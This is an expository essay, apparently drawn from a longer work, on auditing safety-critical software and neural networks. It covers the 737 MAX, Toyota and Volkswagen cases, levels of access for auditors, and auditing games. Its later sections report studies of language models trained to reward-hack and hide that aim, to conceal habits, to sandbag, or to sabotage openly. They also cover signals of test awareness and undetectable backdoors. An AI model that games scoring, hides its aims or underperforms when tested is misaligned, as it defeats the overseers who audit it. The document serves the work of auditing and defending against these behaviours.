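The first Ariane 5 launch, in 1996, shows why strict rules about similarity matter. The rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute after launch. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well for years without ever receiving the input that caused the failure. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster, and one value became too large for the space the program had reserved for it.

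### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles to the oncoming air. Two sensors measured that angle, but MCAS used only one at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings.

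MCAS did what Boeing had specified, and no official investigation traced the crashes to a coding error in it. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in their final report of October 2019 that MCAS's reliance on a single sensor had met all certification requirements, given what Boeing assumed about how pilots would respond.

The MAX's display software, however, did depart from its requirements. Boeing had specified that every MAX would have an alert telling pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the software showed it only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional indicator. Boeing discovered this in 2017, after deliveries had begun, and put off the correction until a later software update. The Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert among the contributing factors because it might have helped mechanics find the bad sensor before the fatal flight. Traceability should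 catch this kind of mismatch, but neither Boeing nor its supplier caught it in time.

The main failure came earlier, in the safety assessment. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in September 2019 that Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly. Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but had not simulated a false sensor reading. The pilots in those tests therefore didn't experience the shaking control column and the conflicting speed and altitude warnings that the crews of both aircraft faced.

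The design, in which one bad sensor could cause the condition, was acceptable because Boeing had classified the condition as "major". If Boeing had judged it catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited the design. Holloway and Graydon had described this weakness the year before the second crash. They wrote that DO-178C takes the requirements and the level as given, so a developer who follows it may correctly implement bad requirements.

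The FAA's delegation of authority to Boeing employees made the error harder to find. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. Pilots were usually assumed to respond within four seconds. Several of the employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

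Boeing also made MCAS much stronger during development. At first MCAS could move the tail surface by 0.6 degrees at a time, and only at high speed. By 2016 it could move the surface by 2.5 degrees, and at low speed as well. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they did not. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge for itself whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

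Not all of the concealment was a result of delegation. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training airline pilots need. They were dealing with the agency as representatives of the manufacturer. (A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.)

An FAA engineer who read the source code could have seen that MCAS used one sensor and could activate repeatedly, but the design documents contained that too. To see the danger, she needed to know how pilots would react, and the best evidence was a simulator result in Boeing's files. An auditor would have been better off with access to that result than with access to all the source code.

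Congress changed the law in 2020, and the FAA revised its guidance on safety assessments in 2024. If a design depends on the crew's response to a problem, the manufacturer should now verify that pilots will notice it and can reasonably be expected to deal with it in time. The FAA still does not consider it feasible to quantify the probability that pilots will fail to do so.

### What the safety record supports

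The best defence of DO-178C is that aircraft software has rarely hurt anyone. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, made a similar argument in 2011, when airliners had been flying with computerised controls for more than 20 years and no fatal crash had been blamed on a software defect. The 737 MAX crashes do not refute that argument if it is about whether code meets its requirements, because the MCAS software met its requirements.

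Software has contributed to close calls in flight. In 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up sharply after leaving Perth because a software error let its computers use data from a sensor that had already failed. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 dived twice without warning, injuring more than 100 people. Australian investigators found that a faulty unit had sent bursts of wrong data, and that the flight computers' method of filtering bad data could not handle that pattern. The second case looks more like the MAX, because the rule the programmers had implemented was itself inadequate.

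The safety record is harder to use as evidence for any particular part of the method, because airliners also have duplicate systems, trained pilots and manufacturers with decades of experience, and nobody has flown a comparable fleet without DO-178C. Holloway and Graydon found that the standard and its companion document often give no reason why a set of objectives is sufficient. The committee that wrote the standard broadly agreed that nearly all of the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less about why. This makes it difficult to identify an adequate substitute when a neural network cannot meet an objective.

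## What reading firmware shows and reading weights does not

In both industries, software approval depends on somebody having read the code, usually someone who works for the developer. An artefact is readable if someone can say, from the artefact alone, what it will do and why. A neural network's weights and structure together determine every output it can produce, but an auditor who had both might still be unable to read them.

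### What survives in firmware

In source code, the bedside monitor's hand-written alarm could take four lines.

```
if (pressure < 65)
    alarm = 1;
else
    alarm = 0;
```

The compiler discards the names "pressure" and "alarm" but keeps the logic. An analyst who copies the firmware out of the monitor can run it through a disassembler, which turns machine code back into a list of instructions. She would see instructions that load a number from memory, compare it with 65, branch on the result, and store a 1 or a 0 elsewhere in memory.

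To find out what the number represents, she traces it back to the routine that reads the blood pressure sensor. She then follows the 1 or 0 forward to the loudspeaker. Now she can say what the alarm will do at 64 and at 66, and why. Firmware often contains other clues, such as the name and version of a bought-in library, which she can check against published lists of defects. The work is slow, and some manufacturers encrypt their firmware to prevent it, but each step helps her with the next.

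### A network with nine numbers

A toy version of the network that predicts falls in pressure uses invented weights and has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Input a is the patient's pressure now, and input b is the pressure a minute ago, both divided by 100. The function f replaces a negative total with zero.

h₁ = f(−2.1a + 0.6b + 1.3)

h₂ = f(−1.4a + 1.9b − 0.5)

score = 0.9h₁ + 1.2h₂ + 0.3

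The monitor warns the nurse when the score passes 0.8. Suppose a patient's pressure has dropped from 90 to 70 in the last minute, so a = 0.7 and b = 0.9.

h₁ = f(−1.47 + 0.54 + 1.3) = 0.37

h₂ = f(−0.98 + 1.71 − 0.5) = 0.23

score = 0.333 + 0.276 + 0.3 = 0.909

The monitor gives a warning. All nine numbers are visible, but none of them corresponds to a rule the way 65 does. The −2.1, for example, is not a pressure, a rate of fall or a limit of any kind.

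This network is small enough to recover the rule with algebra. As long as both hidden units are above zero, the three formulas combine into score = −3.57a + 2.82b + 0.87. The monitor therefore warns when the pressure drops below a limit of 2 millimetres of mercury plus about 79% of the pressure a minute ago. For this patient, the limit is 73. The rule is reasonable, but neither 79% nor 73 appears among the weights.

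The algebra also shows a less reasonable rule at high pressures, where only the second unit is above zero. If the pressure holds steady anywhere above about 183, the monitor warns of a dangerous fall, even though the patient's pressure is far too high and isn't falling. At a steady 190, for example, the score is 0.84. Nobody would have written this as a requirement or spotted it by looking at the weights.

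This worked because each of the two hidden units is either zero or above zero, which gives only four combinations, each with its own formula. A layer of 64 units has up to 2⁶⁴ combinations, about 18 billion billion, and a real network has more layers after that one.

### The argument against reading weights

The case against treating weights as a kind of source code has two premises and a conclusion.

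1. Code review works because parts of the code answer to requirements.
2. Individual weights do not answer to requirements.
3. So having the weights does not let an auditor review a network in that sense.

The toy network supports the second premise. Suppose an engineer changes the 1.9 to 1.8 to reduce false warnings at high pressure. The change helps, because a steady pressure must now exceed about 229 to cause one. But it also lowers the limit for the patient who started at 90 from 73 to 70, so the nurse gets that patient's warning later. The weight affects both behaviours, and no requirement specifies its value. In the alarm, by contrast, changing 65 to 56 breaks one requirement that a reviewer can name.

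Traceability fails here. In aviation terms, Zietsman writes, a trained network has no low-level design that leads from the requirements to the weights. Tracing back from the weights to the requirements fails too. Code that serves no requirement counts against an aircraft developer, and by that standard all nine weights would count against the developer.

The conclusion applies to neural networks, but not to everything learned from data. Training can also produce a short list of rules, such as "warn if the pressure is below 72 and the heart rate above 110", which a nurse could easily check. The conclusion also doesn't apply to the runtime program, where the warning threshold of 0.8 and the divisor of 100 are ordinary constants that an analyst can find in the monitor's firmware. A mistake in either could do as much harm as a bad weight.

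The first premise needs more scrutiny, because it assumes that code review works.

### Two readings of Toyota's code

Toyota began replacing the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the engine's throttle with sensors, a motor and software in the 2002 Camry. After many drivers reported that their cars sped up on their own, the US road safety regulator asked NASA whether the electronics could be responsible. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes what its engineers found with unrestricted access to the design and source code.

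The software team worked from April to August 2010, mainly on the 2005 Camry. NASA had agreed not to take the code away, so the engineers read it in offices Toyota controlled, on computers Toyota supplied. The comments in the code were in Japanese. Toyota flew in specialists for a week or two at a time, and the team sent the company more than 100 requests for information. Even with all the source code, the reviewers relied heavily on Toyota to explain it.

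NASA's team also ran automatic tools on the code. Coverity issued 418 warnings and CodeSonar, which the FDA's investigators had used, issued more than 2,000, with no significant overlap between the two sets. Another program explored every possible sequence of events in simplified models of the throttle software. NASA examined more than 280,000 lines of code and found no path by which the software alone would open the throttle wide, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur".

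Michael Barr, an expert witness for people suing Toyota, read the code later and came to a different conclusion. In a text that Benjaminson (2014) reposted, he wrote that his team had read more of the code than NASA had, for more vehicles and over more months. He wrote that they had also examined parts NASA didn't have time for, including the internals of the operating system and the program on a second processor that monitored the first.

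One disagreement between Barr's team and Toyota was about the stack, the part of memory where a program keeps temporary values. If the stack overflows, it overwrites whatever is stored next to it. Toyota had said the software used at most 41% of the stack. Barr's figure was 94%, according to Dunn in *Toyota's killer firmware*, not counting routines that call themselves, which can use much more. Barr argued that corrupted memory could stop a program he called "Task X", which set the throttle angle, and leave the throttle open. His team reproduced a loss of throttle control in test cars.

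In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a 2007 crash in which a 2005 Camry sped out of control, killing one woman and injuring another. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation (Insurance Journal, 2013). Before the trial, Toyota had denied that its electronics could cause unintended acceleration in any real-world scenario (Claims Journal, 2013). It settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

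The technical dispute continued after the verdict. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) attacked Barr's testimony, though its author disclosed that several carmakers had hired his company since he reviewed the trial materials. Philip Koopman, the plaintiffs' other software expert, was still answering critics at the end of 2017.

The two readings conflict less than the headlines about them did. NASA looked for a path to an open throttle and did not find one, while Barr described a path that began with corrupted memory. Neither could show what the software did in the car that crashed because, as NASA had noted, these cars could not record the software's state before such an event. The jury also had other evidence. According to Koopman (2014), the plaintiffs took 150 feet of skid marks to mean that the throttle was open while the driver was braking.

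So code review is less reliable than the first premise suggests, and its result depends on how much time the reviewers have and which files they open. But the experts could disagree about specific claims, which another engineer with the same code could check by recalculating stack use or stopping Task X in a test car. Nobody can make a comparable claim about an individual weight in a network, such as the 40,000th.

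### The Volkswagen switch

Toyota's reviewers were looking for a mistake. At Volkswagen the unwanted behaviour was deliberate, and the company had every reason to hide it.

Regulators measured exhaust emissions in a laboratory, where a driver followed a published schedule of speeds with the car's wheels on rollers. In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University drove two Volkswagen diesels on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. One emitted up to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and the other up to 20 times. These tests needed no access to the software, but they showed only that the cars behaved differently on the road, not how or why.

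Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, found the mechanism in the firmware of the engine's control computer. Part of the program calculated what the documentation called an "acoustic condition". When the engine started, the program treated the car as under test. It then compared the time and distance travelled with up to seven pairs of curves. Each pair gave the shortest and longest distance a car could have covered at each moment of a particular driving schedule, and several pairs closely matched official tests. Once the car had strayed outside every pair, the program stopped treating the drive as a test and switched to other engine settings.

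Most of those curves are just lists of numbers, as weights are. An auditor can read them because the surrounding code uses each list for a specific purpose, such as giving the minimum or maximum distance after a certain number of seconds. In a network, the surrounding code uses every weight in the same way, multiplying it by a number and adding the result to a total.

The researchers learned what many of the names meant from leaked documents that car enthusiasts who modify engines trade. The documents came from Bosch, which made the computer and wrote its software. But the researchers then wrote a tool that needed only the firmware. It looked for pairs of curves that the program checked against the same measurement, and it found potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 firmware files. In at least 247 of them, the condition changed the settings for exhaust recirculation, which reduces nitrogen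 oxides. Four files from December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating, also checked the angle of the steering wheel.

The tool finds only switches that use curves, so it would have missed a timer that the same researchers found by hand in a Fiat 500X. The car's software cleaned the catalyst less often once the engine had been running for 1,600 seconds, or just under 27 minutes, about as long as a standard test. Fiat Chrysler had said that its diesels had no way of detecting a test. Someone reading the code could see the 1,600-second threshold and what depended on it.

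### Looking for a switch in a network

A network could contain something similar without anyone having planned it. Suppose the landing aid's maker trained its network partly on simulated images and tested it only on simulated ones, and the simulator draws runway edges a little too cleanly. The network might learn to rely on clean edges and estimate distances very accurately only when it has them. It would then do better in the tests than in the air. Flights could expose the difference, as road tests did for Volkswagen. But an engineer who examined the weights would find no timer and no curves, because the dependence on clean edges could be spread over thousands of weights that also serve other functions.

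Interpretability researchers try to find such things by studying groups of weights and the signals that pass between units. Their work is the best challenge to the argument against reading weights, because the second premise is about individual weights, and a group of weights may well have an identifiable job. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives interpretability as one of the main reasons to let auditors access the weights.

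Some groups of weights do have identifiable jobs. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI described a unit in an image network that responded to cars, and showed that it combined signals from units for windows, car bodies and wheels. But the next layer spread the information about cars over units that mostly responded to dogs, so an auditor who labelled those "dog units" would have been partly wrong.

Work on language models has gone further but met the same difficulty. In March 2025 Anthropic traced how one of its models added two-digit numbers. One group of internal features estimated the size of the answer, and another worked out the last digit. When asked how it did the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, so its explanation would have misled an auditor. But Anthropic reported that its tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and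 that even a short prompt could take hours of work. The same month, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a popular way of splitting a model's signals into meaningful features was worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler technique, and they made that line of work a lower priority.

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model it released in September 2025, may be the closest anyone has come to finding a Volkswagen switch in a network. The company's researchers found internal signals that were stronger when a conversation looked like a test. When they suppressed some of these signals, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This evidence is useful for an audit because it links part of the network to a difference in behaviour, but it is much vaguer than a limit of 1,600 seconds, and the researchers knew what they were looking for.

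Interpretability is therefore better for detecting a switch than for ruling one out. If an auditor of the landing aid finds signals that respond to clean edges, and suppressing them makes the distance estimates worse, she has evidence of a switch. If she finds nothing, a switch may still be there in a form she did not think to look for. Firmware analysts have this problem too, as in the Fiat case, but they can list every branch in a program and ask what each one is for.

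In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under a common assumption in cryptography, that a dishonest developer who trains certain simple kinds of network can hide a backdoor that no one could detect in a realistic amount of computing time, even with all the weights. The proof does not cover every kind of network or show how often developers would try this. But it means that having the weights does not guarantee that an auditor can find a backdoor.

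### Calculating without reading

An auditor who can't interpret the weights can still calculate with them. In the toy network's combined formula, each extra millimetre of mercury in the current pressure lowers the score by about 0.036. The patient who dropped from 90 to 70 has a score 0.109 above the threshold, so a reading just over 3 millimetres higher would have cancelled the warning. If the pressure sensor is accurate only to within 5 millimetres, its error alone could do that, and the auditor can work this out without interpreting any of the nine numbers.

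A computer can do the same for all 2,000 readings that go into the real network and work out which small changes to them would lower the score fastest. With query access alone, an auditor has to search for such changes by trial and error. Casper and colleagues argue that attacks based on the weights find rare failures more reliably and efficiently, though measuring how much that adds in practice would take experiments that compare auditors with different access. With the weights, an auditor can also retrain a copy of the network and see what changes, or try to prove something about its behavior over a whole range of inputs.

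Researchers have sometimes recovered weights from devices in use, so a manufacturer that never discloses its weights cannot be certain they will stay secret.

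## Levels of access to a model, and whether queries are enough

A company can give an auditor partial access to a model. The auditor might only be able to try inputs, or might see some of the network's internal values, or might get a copy of the weights and retrain the model. The company might instead share its records of how it made the network. Researchers disagree about how much of this access an audit needs, and some have begun to test this by giving auditors different access to the same models.

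### Five kinds of access

An auditor with query access can only choose inputs and see outputs. Each time she queries the bedside monitor, she learns whether a pressure signal causes a warning. She learns more from each query to the landing aid, because its network outputs distances in metres rather than a yes or no.

Partial access adds some of the numbers behind the output, such as scores, probabilities or the signals inside a layer or two. In the monitor, the most useful number is the score that the firmware compares with 0.8. If the monitor stays silent, the auditor can see whether the score was 0.79 or 0.10, and can work out how many falls the monitor would have caught with a threshold of 0.7.

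Weight access covers the weights and everything the auditor can calculate from them. Suppose she wants to know how much each of the 2,000 pressure readings affects one patient's score. With the score alone, she has to change each reading slightly, one at a time, which takes 2,001 queries including one for the original signal. With the weights, a computer can get all 2,000 answers by running the calculation once forwards and once backwards. For a landing aid image with a million pixels, changing one pixel at a time takes about a million queries. This is why Casper and colleagues describe many query-based attacks as inefficient versions of attacks that use the weights.

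An auditor who has the right to retrain or modify a copy of the model can switch off some units or continue the training, then see what changes. If the monitor misses falls in patients with irregular heartbeats, and training the copy on 50 more recordings of such patients fixes this, the supplier probably used too few of them. Anyone who has the weights can do this, though a contract may forbid it. A company can also offer retraining as a service without revealing the weights, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-3.5.

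Development access means access to the training data, training code, documents and staff. It is separate from the other levels, since a supplier could share all its records but withhold the trained network. Cen and Alur give an example of what such records can reveal. Around 2017, one of the formulas that ranked posts on Facebook gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021. The monitor's supplier could have made a similar choice by penalising false warnings five times as heavily as missed falls. An auditor with queries might notice that the monitor rarely warns, but she would need the training code to learn that the supplier had trained it to do so.

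| Access | What the auditor can calculate | A question still open for the monitor | A question still open for the landing aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Error rates on the inputs she has, and the effect of changing an input | Is there a pattern of falling pressure, absent from her recordings, that it always misses? | Does some untried image give a badly wrong distance? |
| Partial | How close each output came to a threshold, and some of the signals that led to it | Could any error of 5 millimetres of mercury in the sensor cancel this warning? | Which of the network's parts respond to runway edges? |
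| Weights | The effect of every reading or pixel, every internal signal, and sometimes a proof | Which hospitals did the recordings come from? | Did the maker train on simulated images, real ones or both? |
| Retraining a copy | The effect of extra training, or of removing part of the network | Did the supplier know about the missed falls? | How accurately did the maker measure the true distances in its training images? |
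| Development records alone | The make-up of the training data, and whether any patient appears in both training and test sets | How often does the finished network miss a fall in our patients? | How far off are the finished network's estimates in haze? |

Writers on AI often call weight access "white-box", but they define the term differently. Casper and colleagues include the right to retrain the model, while Cen and Alur include the training procedure and source code. Anyone who reports a white-box audit should therefore list what access the auditors had.

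### Why queries might not be enough

If each of the monitor's 2,000 readings could be any whole number from 0 to 300, the number of possible signals would have nearly 5,000 digits. Casper and colleagues start from this problem. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the inputs, and without further assumptions no finite number of queries guarantees anything about the rest. (With assumptions, for example about which patients will use the monitor, statistics can say a good deal.)

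Auditors choose inputs that seem relevant, and Casper and colleagues argue that this biases the results towards problems the auditor already has in mind. They cite research on failures that ordinary test sets miss, such as those caused by prompts that get a language model to ignore its safeguards, images with tiny deliberate changes, and hidden triggers. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

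They then have to show that access to the internals would do better. Their evidence for attacks based on the weights is strongest for image networks, which helps an auditor of the landing aid. For language models, they concede that some query-based attacks are competitive. For several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret, researchers designed the attack on an open model and then tried it on the closed one. An auditor of the monitor could try the same approach by training a substitute network on her own recordings. So some of this evidence shows that having weights helps, though not necessarily the weights of the product under audit.

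Casper and colleagues also argue that internals can provide evidence that a failure is absent, whereas queries can only show that one exists. Suppose the auditor worries that the landing aid's network treats simulated images differently from real ones. She could train a small classifier to tell, from the network's internal signals alone, which kind of image it is processing. If no classifier can do this, the network probably doesn't base its estimates on the difference. But if hers fails, a better one might still succeed.

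Their last argument concerns the development records. Researchers who examined widely used collections of training images and text found hateful and abusive material that earlier users had overlooked. Records also help an auditor trace a fault to a decision someone made, which she must do to judge whether the developer acted responsibly. The argument for retraining is based on the finding that a small number of harmful examples can undo a language model's safety training. That risk matters less for the monitor, because its users cannot retrain it.

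This supports the conclusion that access to weights and records allows substantially more scrutiny. The paper's title makes the stronger claim that queries are insufficient for "rigorous" audits, which is true if a rigorous audit has to look for rare failures and their causes. A hospital that only wants to know how many falls the monitor misses may not need that kind of audit.

While lobbying over a draft of the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google said that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

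### Why to start with queries

Cen and Alur recommend query access as the minimum for an audit, mainly because the results show how the system itself behaves. For example, an auditor can observe whether the monitor stays silent during a fall.

Their other reasons are practical. Queries reveal less about trade secrets and patients than weights or records would. An auditor can also test situations that haven't happened yet, and reuse the same test when the product changes. If the supplier replaces the monitor's network with one that has a completely different structure, a hospital can play it the same 500 recordings and compare the results without a neural network specialist.

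Cen and Alur go too far when they write that the results of such audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. Regulators got genuine outputs from Volkswagen's cars, but those outputs did not represent how the cars behaved on the road. Cen and Alur seem aware of this problem, since they leave to future work the question of how to ensure that audit evidence reflects the deployed system. For the monitor, their claim is most nearly true if a hospital tests a unit from its own wards, and weakest if the supplier runs the queries on its own computers and sends back the answers.

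They also say that queries are not always enough, for example when someone harmed by a system needs to know why its developer designed it that way.

### What the disagreement is about

The two positions are compatible on this point, because query access can be both necessary and insufficient. They differ on when an auditor should get more access, partly because they concern different kinds of audit.

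Cen and Alur's running example is a New York City law on software that helps employers choose job applicants. The law requires auditors to compare how often the software selects people of different sexes and races, and queries measure such rates well. A hospital that compares missed falls in men and women has a similar task. Casper and colleagues care most about rare failures, where queries are weakest. An engineer who asks whether the landing aid could ever be 20 metres wrong about the centreline is looking for a failure of this kind.

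Cen and Alur treat the risk of exposing secrets as a reason to keep access narrow unless the audit question requires more access. Casper and colleagues think developers can reduce that risk to an acceptable level, for example by letting auditors run calculations on weights they cannot copy.

Cen and Alur offer a useful way to decide the matter by asking who has to prove what. If the auditor presumes that a product meets a requirement until she finds strong evidence that it does not, the company does best by disclosing little. If she presumes that the product fails until the company convinces her otherwise, the company has a reason to disclose more.

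Regulators of medical devices and aircraft mostly require the manufacturer to make its case before it gets approval. If the maker of a landing aid claims a limit on the error for every image in some set, it has to support that claim, and it already has the weights. An independent researcher with a second-hand monitor doesn't have the weights and has to find the failures herself, and nobody is obliged to help her.

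### Auditing games

Arguments about access depend on predictions about what auditors would find. Researchers have started to test these predictions with games in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another tries to discover it.

In 2025 Anthropic reported training a language model to seek high marks from an automatic scoring system, even by exploiting the system's mistakes, and to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026), and those teams had the weights and the training data. The fourth could only send queries and failed to find it (Goyal, Cen and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026).

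The successful teams looked for revealing features among the model's internal signals, searched the training data and tried unusual prompts. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of research on deceptive models, treats these three approaches as complementary. No single method won the game, and because the successful teams had both weights and data, the results cannot show how much either contributed. One team's failure is also weak evidence that queries are not enough. An automated auditor from the same company later found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations in parallel, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025).

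Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to disclose it. An automated investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its habit. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

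With ordinary conversation, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58% and needed only queries. The next two best tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, also needed only queries. Tools that read or altered internal signals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four points on models with tougher training against confession.

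More information made some investigations worse because the investigator followed false leads. One tool changed the models' internal signals to make them more honest, but the models then often admitted to faults they did not have. One group of models had a hidden habit of scepticism about laws to regulate AI. The investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary conversation, in 8 using a tool that splits internal signals into features, and in 15 using each of two query tools.

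These query tools require more control than many customers get, since the auditor must be able to feed the model raw text or write the beginning of its answer. How well they work also depends on whether the model explains its decisions faithfully. *Pando* (2026) compared methods with equal numbers of queries and found that when the explanations were faithful, asking the model matched or beat every internal method. Internal access helped only when the method picked out the features that mattered for the decision, and most methods failed to do this.

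Internal signals may also mean little without something to compare them with. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a search for tasks that someone had corrupted during a model's training. Using measurements of the internal states, the search ranked the corrupted task among the top three suspects in all 108 tampered models, but only when the auditor also had clean models trained on the same task. The bedside monitor's manufacturer would probably not have a clean version of its supplier's network.

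The results were worse when the opponents tried hard to mislead the auditors. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five language models, two of which performed below their ability on some tests. The team had the weights but at first could not retrain the models. After 160 person-hours, it had classified one model correctly, and the only model it was confident about deploying was one of the two underperforming ones. When allowed to retrain the models and given another 80 person-hours, it classified two of the five correctly, still no better than tossing a coin.

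Tests of the internal signals had suggested deception in one of the cheating models, but the team did not trust those tests because harmless oddities in other models also triggered them. Retraining was the most useful form of access the team gained. Training on a single correct worked example brought out the full ability of both cheating models. But retraining sometimes improved the honest models too, so a better score afterward did not prove that a model had been holding back.

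Auditors do better when a model does not hide its behaviour, and how well a flaw is hidden may matter as much as their level of access. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company openly, and did not flag either of two harmless ones.

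### What carries over to small networks

All of these games used language models, and the best query tools depended on that. The monitor's network takes 2,000 numbers and returns one, so an auditor cannot ask it what it is trying to do or get it to finish a sentence. In *Pando*'s terms, the network gives no explanation, so its auditor cannot rely on the finding that queries do best with faithful explanations.

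The flaws in the games are also different, because someone deliberately trained the model to have them, usually in a short extra round of training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary a lot with how the model acquired the behaviour, and may not transfer to behaviour that arises naturally. If the monitor misses falls in patients with irregular heartbeats, the likely cause is a shortage of training examples, and nobody has trained the network to conceal the flaw.

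The closest evidence for embedded networks comes from Goyal and colleagues, including Sarah Cen, who had argued two years earlier for queries as the minimum level of access. They trained 3,150 small classifiers, each with five inputs and fewer than 900 weights and offsets. The auditor was also a neural network, and they varied how much of each classifier it was given, how many queries it could make, and how large a program it had to analyse the results.

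One task was to estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups of people. With a reasonably large analysis program, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the error in the estimated difference by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the difference can be at most 1. Access to the internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected, because the averages can be calculated from the outputs. A hospital that wants to compare how often the monitor warns for men and women should focus on getting enough recordings of both.

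The other task tested whether an auditor could detect cheating by the company, which sometimes returned the network's answer to a different input from the one the auditor sent. In the monitor's case, the supplier would receive a difficult recording, run an easier one and report that result. Goyal and colleagues measured detection by the chance that the auditor's program would rank a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the auditor saw only yes-or-no answers, that chance stayed at 0.5 however many queries she made. Access to the score behind the answer and the signals from all the hidden layers raised it to about 0.69 on average. Detection in this task therefore required more than yes-or-no answers, but it was still unreliable with the extra access. An auditor could avoid the problem by testing a monitor in her own possession.

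They also tried to detect lies by four large language models. Using 100 replies with the signals from one internal layer worked slightly better than using 3,000 replies without them (0.92 against 0.90), and using 3,000 replies with those signals scored 0.98. But programs that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had learned to detect averaged only 0.67 on other kinds, and for some lies extra access made them worse. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a test developed on known failures will detect other kinds.

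Even the small classifiers differ from a real product. They had five inputs instead of 2,000, and their data was artificial. The analysis programs learned from more than 1,000 similar networks for which the researchers knew the correct answers, but no auditor has 1,000 bedside monitors with known faults. The researchers also varied access to the networks' internal signals, but did not test what the weights or training data would add. None of these experiments used a medical or aviation network.

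They support Cen and Alur more on average behaviour, and Casper and colleagues more on checking whether a company's answers are genuine. On rare failures, which matter most for the landing aid, the evidence still comes mainly from research on attacks against image networks.

### Which claims need which access

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that inspecting a model's weights can fail to reveal a backdoor. They also proved that some tampering cannot be detected with any realistic number of queries.

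This table gives the least access that could support each claim. In several rows the auditor also needs good data.

| Claim | Least access that supports it | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| "The monitor missed 7 of 100 dangerous falls in our unit." | Queries, with records of what happened to the patients | Development records do not show how the finished network behaves |
| "The monitor warns about as often for women as for men." | Queries, with enough recordings of both | The make-up of the training data does not settle it |
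| "The monitor almost warned for this patient." | Partial access, to the score | The monitor is equally silent at 0.79 and 0.10 |
| "The supplier's answers came from the recordings we sent." | A monitor in the auditor's hands; otherwise partial access gives some evidence | The supplier could have run a different recording |
| "These units make the distance estimate depend on clean runway edges." | Weights, and the right to modify a copy | Queries can show the dependence but not where it arises |
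| "More recordings of irregular heartbeats would cure these misses." | The right to retrain a copy, with the extra recordings | Counting the misses does not show what would cure them |
| "The distance from the centreline is wrong by no more than two metres for every image in this set." | Weights, with an exact definition of the set | An untried image could break the limit |
| "The supplier trained the network on patients like ours." | Development access, to the training data or trustworthy records of it | Many different sets of patients could lead to similar behaviour |
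| "The network in this monitor is the one the regulator assessed." | The installed model, with a trustworthy record of the assessed one | Two different networks can agree on every test |
| "Nobody has hidden a trigger in the network." | No level establishes this; weights and development access together give the best evidence | A trigger can escape both queries and inspection of the weights |

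## How much testing alone can establish

Anyone with query access can run trials and count the failures. The strength of the claim that count supports depends on the number of trials and how closely they resemble real use. Even zero failures would support only a limited claim, and an auditor can work out that limit before testing starts.

### A run without failures

Suppose the landing aid fails on each approach with some unknown probability p, and that the result of one approach has no influence on the next. The chance that it gets through one approach is 1 − p, so the chance that it gets through n approaches in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run does not show that p is zero, but it does make large values of p hard to believe. If the auditor rejects any value that would have given a clean run less than 5% of the time, the largest value she has to keep is the one that satisfies

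(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

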